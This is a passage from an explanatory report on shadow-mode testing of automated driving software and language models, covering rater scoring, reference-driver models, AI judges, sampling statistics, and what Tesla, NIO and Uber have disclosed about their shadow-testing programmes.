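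In a constructed test, researchers can decide beforehand whether the human is right, but on a real road somebody has to work that out afterwards. In *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), which tests software that chooses between a human's plan and an automated one, the researchers wrote 40 scenarios and marked each human plan as correct or incorrect from the start.

### Expert review and rated paths

The simplest method is to show the clip to experienced drivers or safety engineers and ask whether the model's decision was acceptable. The wording of the question affects the answer. "Would an average driver have done this?" is hard to answer, partly because the human baseline depends on the road, the weather, the vehicle and the driver (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The paper also discusses negligence, the legal idea of failing to take the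 care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. Whether the model took that care is a better question for reviewers, because it concerns one decision in one situation.

Reviewers should see the candidate paths without being told which is the driver's, and should base their first judgment only on the scene up to the moment of decision. A reviewer who has already watched a cyclist swerve, for example, will find it hard to believe that the swerve was unpredictable.

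Waymo's rater feedback score allows for more than one good path. In Xu and colleagues' dataset, trained raters find the moment at which a critical event becomes visible. They choose three five-second paths from a software-generated set, including at least one good one, and rate each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several problems occur together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. With only the fixed deduction, a path whose sole fault was a collision would keep 8 points, above that minimum. A team judging shadow clips would do better to fail any path that leads to a collision.

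The model's own path then earns a score according to how close it comes to the rated ones. For a rated path with score s, the model receives

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m = max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat)

Δ_long and Δ_lat are the model's distances from the rated path along and across the road, and the two τ values are the permitted distances. At about 40 km/h and above, the permitted distances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At lower speeds they shrink, to as little as half these values. The calculation takes the best score from the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

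Suppose the best path is rated 10, and the model's path is 5 metres ahead of it after three seconds and 7 metres ahead after five, with no sideways difference. At three seconds m is 1.25, which gives a score of 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6. At five seconds the model is within the permitted distance and gets the full 10. Its final score is the average of the two, 7.8.

Scoring by human raters is better than comparing the model with one driver. Across 19 models submitted by research teams, Xu and colleagues found that average displacement error (ADE) was only weakly related to the rater score. One model's ADE was among the lowest, but its rater score was much lower than most. The study's recordings also mix manual and automated driving, so ADE partly measures similarity to Waymo's software rather than to a person.

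The score still has gaps that matter for safety. A path within a metre of a good one earns full marks, even if the difference makes it hit a cyclist. Because scores can't fall below 4, a model that turns right when every rated path turns left scores no lower than one that is merely well outside the permitted distance. Teams using the score should report how many clips received the minimum as well as the average. Raters could also see how other road users moved later in the recording, so hindsight may have influenced their ratings.

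### Continuing the scene in simulation

Reviewers often can't tell by eye whether the model's path would have ended in a collision. A simulation can check this by starting from the saved moment and moving a virtual car along that path. As with VAAFO's virtual cars, the result becomes less reliable as the virtual car departs from the recording.

The simulated car may also not follow the planned path exactly. NAVSIM passes each four-second plan through a controller that steers and accelerates a simple model of a car, then scores the resulting motion. Zhu and colleagues found that this can hide rough plans. When developers trained one driving model further to raise its score, the average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration or braking rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Two reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions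 about the same decision if one looks at the logged plan and the other at the simulation. The simulation's controller should at least match the one the car would use in service.

### Comparing with a careful and competent driver

Testers can compare the system's decision with what a computer model of a good driver would do, rather than with what the human driver did. Under the rule on Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, an automated vehicle is to blame if it crashes in a scenario where a careful and competent driver would not.

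Who is blamed for a crash can depend on the choice of reference driver, because one may avoid a crash that another cannot. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares four reference models. One, based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds once the time to collision falls below a limit. From 72 km/h it needs about 40 metres to stop. Another, the regulation's own careful and competent driver, first releases the accelerator and then increases its braking to 7.59 m/s². A third brakes only gently.

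Waymo (2022) introduced a reference of its own, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), and described it as a consistently attentive driver that "simply does not exist in the human population". In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated NIEON and Waymo's driving software in 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. NIEON removed 84% of the serious injury risk, and Waymo's software removed 93%. The study is a useful demonstration of the method, but 16 conflicts is a small sample.

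In June, Waymo (2026) announced Reference Driver (ReD), a successor to NIEON that it uses to assess how well its software avoids crashes. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models what the person does next, including braking, swerving and changing plans as the situation develops. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that responds to possible collisions. The driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size grows, but can't detect very slow growth. It then imagines many possible movements for that vehicle, favouring those that follow the rules of the road until the vehicle breaks one. It compares its current plan with what a driver wants, which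 includes avoiding collisions, staying in lane and not braking harshly. The worse the plan looks, the faster "surprise" builds up. When the total passes a threshold, the driver searches a limited number of new plans and picks the best. Moving a foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds.

In one example, the simulated driver is following a car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car ahead brakes hard. The driver detects the braking after 0.6 seconds and, 0.6 seconds later, decides to brake. The driver's car begins to slow 1.4 seconds after the car ahead did.

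Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it without further adjustment on a third, in which another car turned right into the driver's path at an intersection. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. When an oncoming car drifted into the lane at a medium angle, most people in a simulator study collided with it, as did the model in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced its collision rate to 51.6%.

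These collisions show that the model is realistic, but they also make it debatable as a standard. Waymo calls ReD careful and competent, but its data came largely from ordinary people, including some who crashed. If a driving system hit that oncoming car, testers who compared it with the model would tend to excuse it, even though a computer might have had time to avoid the collision. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, warns that a less skilled reference driver could lead testers to accept unsatisfactory safety. Whether the standard should be a typical attentive human or the best response physically possible is a policy decision.

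A reference driver also needs testing. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published driver model to 3,279 real lane changes and then put it in the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them. ReD has far better support, but Schumann and colleagues note that it deals with only one other vehicle at a time, assumes that this vehicle won't react, and is untested outside situations from English-speaking countries.

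A reference driver like ReD is attractive for shadow testing because it doesn't depend on the person in the car. Waymo says that ReD is fully automated and could run on thousands of scenarios. A team could therefore apply such a model to a sample of moments when the human and the language model agreed, and find some of the mistakes they shared. ReD would be little help with disagreements about courtesy or lane choice, since its published tests cover only collision avoidance.

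### AI judges of driving clips

The published evidence suggests that another off-the-shelf language model isn't good enough to judge the clips, though ten thousand are a lot for people to watch. Sun and colleagues tested several judges on 1,083 windows that people had labelled. They measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen reasonable clip above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. GPT-5.4 reached 48.6% and Gemini 3.1 reached 56.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better. DriveJudge reached 78.9%. It is a smaller vision-language model that the researchers trained to decide which driving rules apply and then pass the measurements to ordinary software.

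At one cut-off, GPT-5.4 scores much higher on simple accuracy, with 76.7% of its verdicts matching the human labels. A judge that approved every clip would score the same, because 76.7% of the clips were labelled reasonable.

Figures are higher when the judge chooses the better of two paths. DriveJudge matched the preferred path in 82.8% of 862 pairs, compared with about 55% for the untrained models and 70.5% for displacement error, which takes no account of the scene. *DriveCritic* (2025) reports 76.0% for another specially trained judge. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-4 produced the preference labels in their test and people then checked them, so these figures may overstate agreement with what people would have chosen unaided.

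*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a much higher kappa of 0.96 between the language model DeepSeekV3 and human graders. However, DeepSeekV3 had the much easier job of comparing written answers about driving videos with reference answers. A shadow-test team could use such a judge to check whether a model's description of a scene matches a human's, but not whether the model's path was safe.

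An AI judge is useful for sorting clips so that people see the most worrying ones first. The team still needs people to review a random sample to estimate how many clips are unsafe.

### From a sample to an estimate

Suppose a shadow test produces 1,000,000 decision points, and the model disagrees with the driver at 10,000 of them, or 1%. Reviewers watch a random sample of 300 disagreements and find six in which the model's decision was unsafe. That is 2% of the sample, so the best estimate is 200 unsafe decisions among the 10,000 disagreements.

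The sample is small, so the estimate is rough. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02, n = 300 and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the range is 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 90 to 430 unsafe decisions. If reviewers checked four times as many clips and found the same 2%, the range would narrow to about 135 to 300 decisions.

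The calculation assumes that the reviewers are right and the clips are independent. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of safe decisions as unsafe, they would on average find six "unsafe" decisions in a sample of 300 that contained none. At least two people should therefore check every clip that counts as unsafe. If the model keeps proposing the same bad lane change behind the same truck, one event can fill dozens of clips. Testers should group such clips and count each group as one event.

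The estimate also leaves out errors the model made while agreeing with the driver. The two agreed on 990,000 decisions, and if one in 5,000 of those were unsafe, that would add 198 cases and double the total. A small check can't rule this out. If reviewers watched 300 random moments of agreement and found no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the unsafe rate would be about 3/300, or 1%, which still allows 9,900 unsafe decisions. They would have to watch nearly 15,000 clips without finding an error to lower the limit to 200 unsafe decisions.

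### Setting the threshold before the drive

All of these numbers depend on what counts as a disagreement. The table shows how results for the same model on the same drive might vary with three thresholds for the difference in speed. The figures are invented, and the middle row matches the example above.

| Threshold | Disagreements | Unsafe decisions among them | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 40,000 (4%) | 280 | 0.7% |
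| 10 km/h | 10,000 (1%) | 200 | 2% |
| 20 km/h | 1,500 (0.15%) | 90 | 6% |

A developer who wanted a flattering result could truthfully report either that the model agreed with the driver 99.85% of the time, using the 20 km/h threshold, or that more than 99% of disagreements were harmless, using the 5 km/h threshold. A low threshold catches more of the unsafe decisions, but a sample of 300 clips would then contain only about two unsafe decisions, which makes the estimate even rougher.

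The cut-off used to judge the clips also affects the results. When Sun and colleagues counted driving as reasonable if its rule-based score was above 0.7, the resulting judgments matched human labels in 67% of windows. With a cut-off of 0.9, they matched in 44%.

Before the drive, the team should use earlier recordings to choose the threshold, the time window for matching, the review question and the sample size, and write them down. Ruppert's tram threshold, which was based on how much drivers varied on an easy approach to a stop, is a good model. In *TriDrive* (2026), a study of systems that alert inattentive drivers, researchers froze their sampling and analysis plan nine days before annotators finished labelling the 299 clips. They also tried thresholds fitted to the test data, but labelled those results as retrospective.

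In their results, thresholds expected from earlier data to produce 20 alerts an hour produced between 9 and 25 on the test recordings, depending on the system and on whether driving automation was engaged. A shadow test could likewise produce far more clips than its reviewers can watch. If so, the team should keep the threshold and review a random sample, because raising the threshold after the drive would discard the smaller disagreements unreviewed.

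## What have carmakers and fleets done with shadow mode?

Carmakers can run shadow tests in far more cars than a university can. Tesla has used hundreds of thousands of its customers' cars, and NIO, a Chinese electric-car maker, does something similar. Both companies have explained how this helps them find faults, but neither has published figures that would let an outsider judge how safe the software is. Neither has said that it tested a language model this way.

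### The promised crash statistics

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would carry the hardware for full self-driving, although the software would at first run only in the background. According to The Verge's *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016), the car would register each time the software would have acted. Tesla could then look for crashes that the software would have avoided or caused. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected the data to show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars" and thought that regulators would then be comfortable approving the system. According to Chapman's *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (2016), Musk wanted a statistically significant amount of data before letting the software act.

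The comparison needs three counts. Suppose drivers have H crashes over a distance D, and the software would have avoided A of those but caused C new ones. Its crash rate would be

(H − A + C) / D

Suppose human drivers had 100 crashes and the software would have avoided 60 of them. If the software would also have caused 10 new crashes, it halves the total, but if it would have caused 80, it raises the total by a fifth. Tesla can count the human drivers' crashes directly and can estimate how many the software would have avoided by reconstructing each one. The crashes the software would have caused are much harder to estimate because they never took place. A company that published only the number of avoided crashes could make dangerous software look good.

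In the ten years since the announcement, Tesla does not appear to have published any of these shadow-mode counts. Its letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles describe the programme but not its results. The state requires companies to report each time a human or the software ends autonomous driving in a test car. Shadow miles don't count because a human is driving throughout. Tesla therefore reported no autonomous test miles in California for 2017, as Automotive Testing Technology International notes, but told the state it could draw on "billions of miles" of data from customers' cars. For 2019 it reported 12.2 autonomous miles, all from one demonstration run near its headquarters. In that year's letter, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*, Tesla added that "virtually all customers" agreed to run unfinished features in shadow mode.

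The safety figures that Tesla does publish come from cars steered by its driver-assistance software under human supervision. The Star's *Tesla stopped reporting its Autopilot safety numbers online. Why?* (2022) says that the quarterly reports began in 2018 and stopped in 2021. They later resumed. In Electrek's opinion article *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*, a Tesla owner complains that the company otherwise releases only its total mileage. In September 2024, Tesla began giving monthly updates on the distance between disengagements, but stopped after two months. It reported improvements such as "4x" without the starting figure, so the distance could have grown from 100 miles to 400 or from 10,000 to 40,000.

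Outsiders have had trouble checking figures from active systems too. In 2017 the US regulator NHTSA announced that crash rates in Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. The statistician R.A. Whitfield asked for the data behind the claim. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that NHTSA released the data only after almost two years and a federal lawsuit.

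When Tesla sought European approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention, it again used figures from active driving. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes a presentation that Tesla sent to Swedish officials in April 2026. In it, Tesla claimed that cars using the system travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. The comparison favoured Tesla because it counted only Tesla crashes that set off an airbag, while the national figure included much milder crashes, and because it set Tesla's fairly new cars against a much older national fleet.

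The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved the system that same month. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 test runs by the authority and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW also compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas without it. The Dutch transport minister told parliament that Tesla's published statistics had not been the basis for approval, according to a report carried by Euronext. RDW does not mention shadow data. Tesla may have supplied some in confidence, since RDW told Reuters that the company had "collected a lot of data" without saying what kind. The public record suggests that RDW relied on data from cars the system was driving under supervision, rather than the shadow data Musk had promised in 2016.

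### How Tesla used shadow mode to find faults

Tesla gave its fullest public account of shadow mode in 2021, when Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, spoke at a computer-vision conference. The company wanted to stop using radar and rely on cameras alone, so it needed a neural network that could work out from video where other vehicles were and how fast they were moving. The network did not decide when to brake or steer, and it was not a language model.

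TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) describes how engineers trained the network on a first set of labelled videos and installed it in customers' cars, where it ran silently. They compared its output with the older network's output, the radar readings and the driver's behaviour. Over four months they developed more than 200 triggers for choosing which moments to examine. Some triggers detected contradictions, for example between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others detected scenes that engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof.

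Tesla then had to establish the right answer for each clip. If the silent network placed the car ahead at 30 metres and the radar placed it at 45, at least one of them was wrong. Tesla labelled the recordings with larger networks, which were too slow to run in a car but could use later frames to work out what had been happening in earlier ones. In each of seven rounds, people corrected errors in the labels, and engineers added new clips, retrained the network and sent it back to the cars.

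The finished collection held about a million ten-second clips, with labels for six billion objects. Shapiro, in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, adds that the clips had 36 frames a second, and that Tesla ran the network through them repeatedly until it made no mistakes. That result is limited evidence of how well the network would drive, because a network can learn to handle the clips it has trained on and still fail on a street it hasn't seen.

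The method finds faults efficiently because it discards nearly all of the driving, which was far more than people could have watched to find the useful moments. A million ten-second clips come to about 2,800 hours, or roughly 140,000 kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. That is less than 0.01% of a billion miles, and Tesla had spoken of billions of miles.

But the same clips can't be used to calculate a safety rate. Tesla would first have to report how far the network had run silently, how many errors it had made and what share of them the triggers had caught. The number of clips also depends on how many triggers the engineers set. Because the network changed in each round, an average over the whole programme would not describe any version that customers used.

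Even an accurate error rate for this network would be little help in predicting crashes. Misjudging an oncoming car's distance by five metres can be dangerous when turning across its path, but hardly matters when that car is on the far side of a divided motorway. To find out which errors matter, Tesla would also have had to test the planner that used the network's output.

The triggers could also miss problems. When asked whether software could generate triggers, Karpathy said this would be very hard because a person has to realise that something like a tunnel is a challenge. If nobody had thought of a problem and none of the comparisons showed a contradiction, nothing would trigger the cars to save the clip. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University raised a related objection to relying on ever more data, because some situations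 are unique and a company can't train for them in advance.

Tesla's next major software release, in 2021, dropped radar. Owners soon posted videos of cars lurching out into highways or failing to detect concrete pillars. The videos show that serious faults could remain in a release whose vision network had gone through a very large shadow test, though they don't reveal whether that network or another part of the software caused them.

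### NIO's customer fleet

At a briefing in June 2026, NIO's senior vice president Shaoqing Ren described a more recent programme on a similar scale, which uses hundreds of thousands of customers' cars instead of a dedicated test fleet. ChinaEVHome's *Inside NIO’s Smart Driving Turnaround* (2026) reports that these cars supply more than 40 million kilometres of "safety validation" a month. Ren argued that the most valuable recordings are the unusual cases that matter to a particular model, and that finding them requires running models in the cars continuously. This is the reasoning behind shadow mode, although ChinaEVHome does not use the term.

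Ren also explained why collecting more data isn't enough. In Ren's figures, a 3% improvement in performance needs ten times as much data, 6% needs a hundred times as much, and 18% needs a million times as much. These figures fit the formula

improvement in percent = 3 × log₁₀(k)

where k is how many times larger the data set becomes. Doubling the data would therefore bring an improvement of only about 0.9%. The article doesn't define "performance", so the formula is best taken as an illustration. It does explain why NIO would rather search for a few useful seconds than upload everything, and it fits Weinberger's view that the benefit of extra data shrinks.

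Some of NIO's cars have spare computing power for shadow mode. NVIDIA's *Living in the Future* describes a NIO computer with four main chips. Two process the sensor data, one is a backup, and the fourth is for training in the car and learning from the fleet. A silent model could run on the fourth chip, separately from the driver-assistance software.

The monthly distance is hard to interpret. If 400,000 cars took part, 40 million kilometres would be 100 kilometres per car, probably a small part of what each one drives in a month. The cars' idle computers also run simulations, so some of the distance may be simulated. ChinaEVHome reports that the system makes validation 2.4 times as efficient, but doesn't explain how NIO measured efficiency or give a count of errors or disagreements.

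The software is a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how a scene will develop. Ren called vision-language-action models, the main alternative, a "limited path". The June version, which NIO began sending to more than 700,000 cars, outputs steering, acceleration and braking commands directly instead of first choosing a path. To compare this version with a human driver, testers would have to use the commands themselves or calculate the path those commands would produce.

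### Uber's plan to test its partners' software

Uber reportedly plans to run shadow tests for other companies. It gave up its own self-driving division in 2020, after one of its test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In January 2026 it announced AV Labs, a team that collects driving data for robotaxi developers. Telematics Wire's *Uber launches ‘AV Labs’, to power robotaxi* (2026) reported that Uber would run its partners' software in shadow mode and compare its decisions with those of human drivers. Uber's own announcement, *Accelerating the world’s autonomous future* (Guo, 2026), offers partners help with data, simulation and validation but does not mention shadow mode. Uber has published no shadow results.

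The cars would at least collect data from ordinary city driving. People drive them on normal Uber trips while cameras, radar and laser scanners record the surroundings, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Uber is deploying its own self-driving cars again, just not as robotaxis*. Uber started with one Hyundai Ioniq 5 and aimed to collect at least 2 million miles of data a month by the end of 2026. It plans to deploy 500 such cars that year, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. To reach that target, each car would have to average about 4,000 miles a month, or 130 a day, which seems possible for a car that works full time.

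Any number of companies can use the same recording, but a live test requires the partner's software to run in the car, so each partner might get only a share of those miles as shadow miles. If ten partners took equal turns, each would get 200,000 miles a month. Their software would also receive images from Uber's cameras, which may sit at a different height or angle from the partner's own. That difference alone could cause some disagreements between the software and the driver.

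Uber also has a much larger fleet that collects data but does not do shadow testing. Uber (2026) reports thousands of specially equipped vehicles in dozens of cities. Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* describes outward-facing cameras on cars that other operators own and drive.

Uber's cars could eventually test a language model in shadow mode. Uber's partners include Waymo, which uses a vision-language model to advise its faster driving software. But neither company has announced such a test of that model.

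### Rivian and Li Auto

Fortune (2025) reported that Rivian, a US maker of electric cars, had unveiled a "Large Driving Model" and trained it "like a large language model". The comparison is about how Rivian built and trained the network, and doesn't mean that the network reads or writes text. The company's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said that customers' cars pick out "important and interesting events" for training. Rivian explains that the cars send these events to its servers, where software organises and labels them. Selecting events this way resembles the triggers in a shadow test, but neither account describes a silent model whose decisions Rivian compares with the driver's.

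The Chinese carmaker Li Auto put a vision-language model into customers' cars. Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* (2024) reported its full release in October 2024, as part of the active driving system. Li Auto described a simulated test for its releases. According to KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, the test combined scenes generated by a world model with real cases from the company's records, and Li Auto released only driving models that scored well. The company may have run its vision-language model silently before release, but neither article reports this.

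### What outsiders can check

These examples let us compare what companies have disclosed, but they don't cover the whole industry and can't show what XPeng, Mobileye, Wayve, GM, Waymo or Nvidia may have done.

| Programme | Cars | Software in the background | Compared with | Figures made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2016 to 2019 | Hundreds of thousands of customers' cars | Driver-assistance and self-driving features | Human drivers and the existing Autopilot | Total mileage in round terms |
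| Tesla, 2021 | Customers' cars, number not given | Object-detection network | Older network, radar and driver | Clips, triggers and rounds of retraining |
| NIO, 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of customers' cars | World model | Not stated | Monthly distance |
| Uber, 2026 (reported plan) | 500 data-collection cars planned | Partners' driving software | Human drivers | No shadow results |

Readers cannot work out from any of these figures how often the software disagreed with a driver, or how often it was wrong. That matters little for finding faults, but the 2016 plan to persuade regulators depended on figures that others could trust.

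Tesla has not publicly explained why those figures never appeared, but it has given a reason for withholding details of crashes. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators complain that Tesla regularly redacts the crash reports it must send to NHTSA, claiming confidential business information. They say no other company does this regularly. RDW likewise says commercially sensitive information limits what it can disclose about approvals. Commercial confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold software and customers' videos, but a much weaker one for withholding a count of disagreements and the distance over which they occurred.

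A company might also fear that people would misread such a count, because it depends heavily on the threshold. Independent review would address many of these concerns. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, told Reuters that Tesla should give its safety data to a university for a qualified researcher to verify. For a shadow test, the researcher would need the distance covered by each software version, the thresholds, and a random sample of clips that included moments when the software and the driver agreed.

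If its plan goes ahead, Uber could make a useful comparison of several companies' software by testing it in the same type of car, with the same thresholds. Unlike Tesla and NIO, Uber would be testing software it hadn't written, though it still wouldn't be neutral, because it wants its partners' robotaxis on its network.

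## What does a shadow test reveal about a language model in particular?

A language model can fail in ways that a conventional planner rarely does. It may answer seconds late, describe a pedestrian who isn't there, change its decision when someone rewords the prompt, or give a reason that has nothing to do with the path it chose. A shadow test can record all of this on real roads, but published examples are very hard to find. One search of the preprint server arXiv, for papers from June 2025 onward, found no language model running in shadow beside a human driver on a public road. The search didn't cover news, company websites or older papers, so such tests may exist.

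Most of the evidence comes from simulators and recorded drives. The methods would also work on a shadow log, but the numbers may not hold on real roads.

### The van in Madison

The closest published example is the Ford van test by Huang and colleagues, in which a small network trained in simulation, rather than a human, drove while a vision-language model ran in shadow mode. The network used images from one forward camera to set the van's steering and speed.

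During training, two pathways scored the network's driving. The static pathway uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to determine whether a scene looks more like a clear road or a collision. In the dynamic pathway, when an object detector finds something that may affect safety, a larger VLM processes several recent frames and selects a description. A description such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" lowers the score. On the van, both pathways ran in shadow mode on live images from the forward camera and a second, higher one.

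Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of three scenarios, all on 23 December 2025. They repeated the trials with a second network trained with only the static kind of reward.

| Scenario | Successes, network trained with both pathways | Successes, network trained with the static pathway only |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Getting past an obstacle | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
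| Responding to a stop sign | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to step in 4 times with the first network and 16 times with the second. This is fairly good evidence that the larger VLM improved the training. It doesn't show how well a VLM drives, because small networks controlled the van. The samples are also small, so 15 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 53% to 89% by the Wilson method. Huang and colleagues call the trials a "proof-of-concept case study" and point out that the scenarios were much easier than their simulated routes, where the first network succeeded 27% of the time.

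The shadow signals exposed one weakness. With the second network driving, the static score stayed flat as the van approached a pedestrian and the safety driver had to take over, so the score evidently didn't reflect the danger. But Huang and colleagues don't report how often the larger VLM chose the wrong description or raised a false alarm, and this one example can't show how common such errors are.

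In a replay check on recorded frames, the detector triggered on none of 163 frames of ordinary car-following, 11 of 59 frames with an obstacle (19%) and 30 of 65 frames with a stop sign and pedestrian (46%). When it triggered, the network's desired speed was 0.7 km/h lower at the obstacle and 2.4 km/h lower at the stop sign. The pattern is sensible, but the detector, YOLO, both triggers the dynamic pathway and labelled the hazards in this check. A hazard that YOLO overlooked would be missing from both the trigger count and the hazard count.

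Huang and colleagues also do not report how long the shadow pathways took to produce a score. They timed the driving network at 27 milliseconds per decision. In a separate benchmark on the van's computer, the VLM Qwen3-VL took 580 milliseconds to choose an action such as "accelerate" and needed 24.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.4 gigabytes for the driving system.

### Scoring a late answer

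Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, and the model answers "brake". The distance the car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the time the model takes to answer and a is the braking. At 50 km/h, the car covers 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds and 28 metres in 2 seconds. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 16 metres. A model that answers in 0.3 seconds stops the car with almost 10 metres to spare. A model that takes 2 seconds leaves about 2 metres for braking, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h.

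Both models logged the same correct word, so they get the same score if testers compare each answer with the image that prompted it. Testers should instead score each answer against the situation at the moment it would take effect. A practical rule is to go through the drive in small steps and compare the driver's action at each step with the most recent answer that had arrived by then. Under this rule, the slow model is scored as continuing toward a pedestrian for two seconds, which is what the car would have done if the model had been driving.

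Paths need the same treatment. A path starts from where the car was when the camera took the image, so the part the car has already covered is useless by the time the path arrives. If a model plans three seconds ahead and takes two seconds to answer, only the last second of each path can guide the car. If it takes three seconds or more, the car gets no usable path.

The table shows some measured times. Huang and colleagues made the two measurements on the van's computer. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed driving models tested in simulation, and the GPT-4.1 figures are averages from *CARE Drive*.

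| Model | Time per answer | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Small driving network, in the van | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| Qwen3-VL, in the van | 0.58 s | 8 m |
| SimLingo, writing text only when it is likely to help | 0.55 s | 8 m |
| SimLingo, writing text for every frame | 1.4 s | 19 m |
| CriticVLA | 3.4 s | 48 m |
| GPT-4.1, remote, a few sentences | 4.0 to 5.6 s | 55 to 78 m |
| GPT-4.1, remote, no length limit | 16.6 to 19.9 s | 231 to 276 m |

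The rows come from different computers and tasks, so they aren't a ranking of the models. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may be faster. But the two GPT-4.1 rows show how much of the delay comes from writing. If a team asks the model for a full explanation for engineers to read, the model may become too slow to drive.

Developers can reduce the delay or design around it. Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, ran language models on the computer of a one-tenth-scale car. Storing the models' weights at lower precision and using more efficient software let the models produce text up to 10.5 times as fast. The model also works outside the control loop, occasionally adjusting the settings of a conventional controller, for example to make the ride smoother, while the controller keeps steering at its own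 fixed rate. A delay of a few seconds matters much less in this role, and testers could allow for it when they score the model's advice.

Testers should report the slowest 1% of answers as well as the average delay, since a model that usually answers in half a second may take two seconds when a crowded crossing gives it more to describe. They should also check what was happening on the road during those slow answers. The full delay would include the time the brakes take to respond, which the log can't show because the shadow system never sends them a command.

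### Asking again about the same scene

*CARE Drive*, the overtaking study, measured how much a model's answers can vary. The researchers gave three versions of GPT-4.1 an image from a driving simulator and some written facts. In the scene, the car had been following a cyclist for 24 seconds on a road with a double solid line, which it may not legally cross, and nobody was coming the other way. Most of the experts the researchers relied on recommended overtaking anyway.

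Each model answered every prompt 30 times. Some prompts included 13 human reasons, such as safety, legality, comfort and efficiency, and an instruction to prioritize avoiding physical harm. Some also had instructions to reason step by step or to compare the two options in turn.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 overtook | GPT-4.1 mini overtook | GPT-4.1 nano overtook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
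| Role and human reasons | 20 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Role, reasons and step-by-step reasoning | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Role, reasons and comparison of options | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

If a model overtakes with probability p, two runs on the same scene give different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p). For GPT-4.1 with the human reasons alone, p is about two-thirds, so two runs would differ 44% of the time. A model that never overtakes in 30 runs may still be inconsistent, because its true overtaking rate could be as high as about 10%.

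Consistency is also different from good judgement. Without the reasons, the models were perfectly consistent and disagreed with the experts every time. Some people would prefer the models' decisions because they obeyed the law. The important result for a shadow test is that rewording the prompt moved GPT-4.1 from never overtaking to always overtaking in the same road situation.

The researchers then added an oncoming car and varied the situation in 120 combinations, again with 30 runs of each. They summarised GPT-4.1's decisions with the formula

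ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

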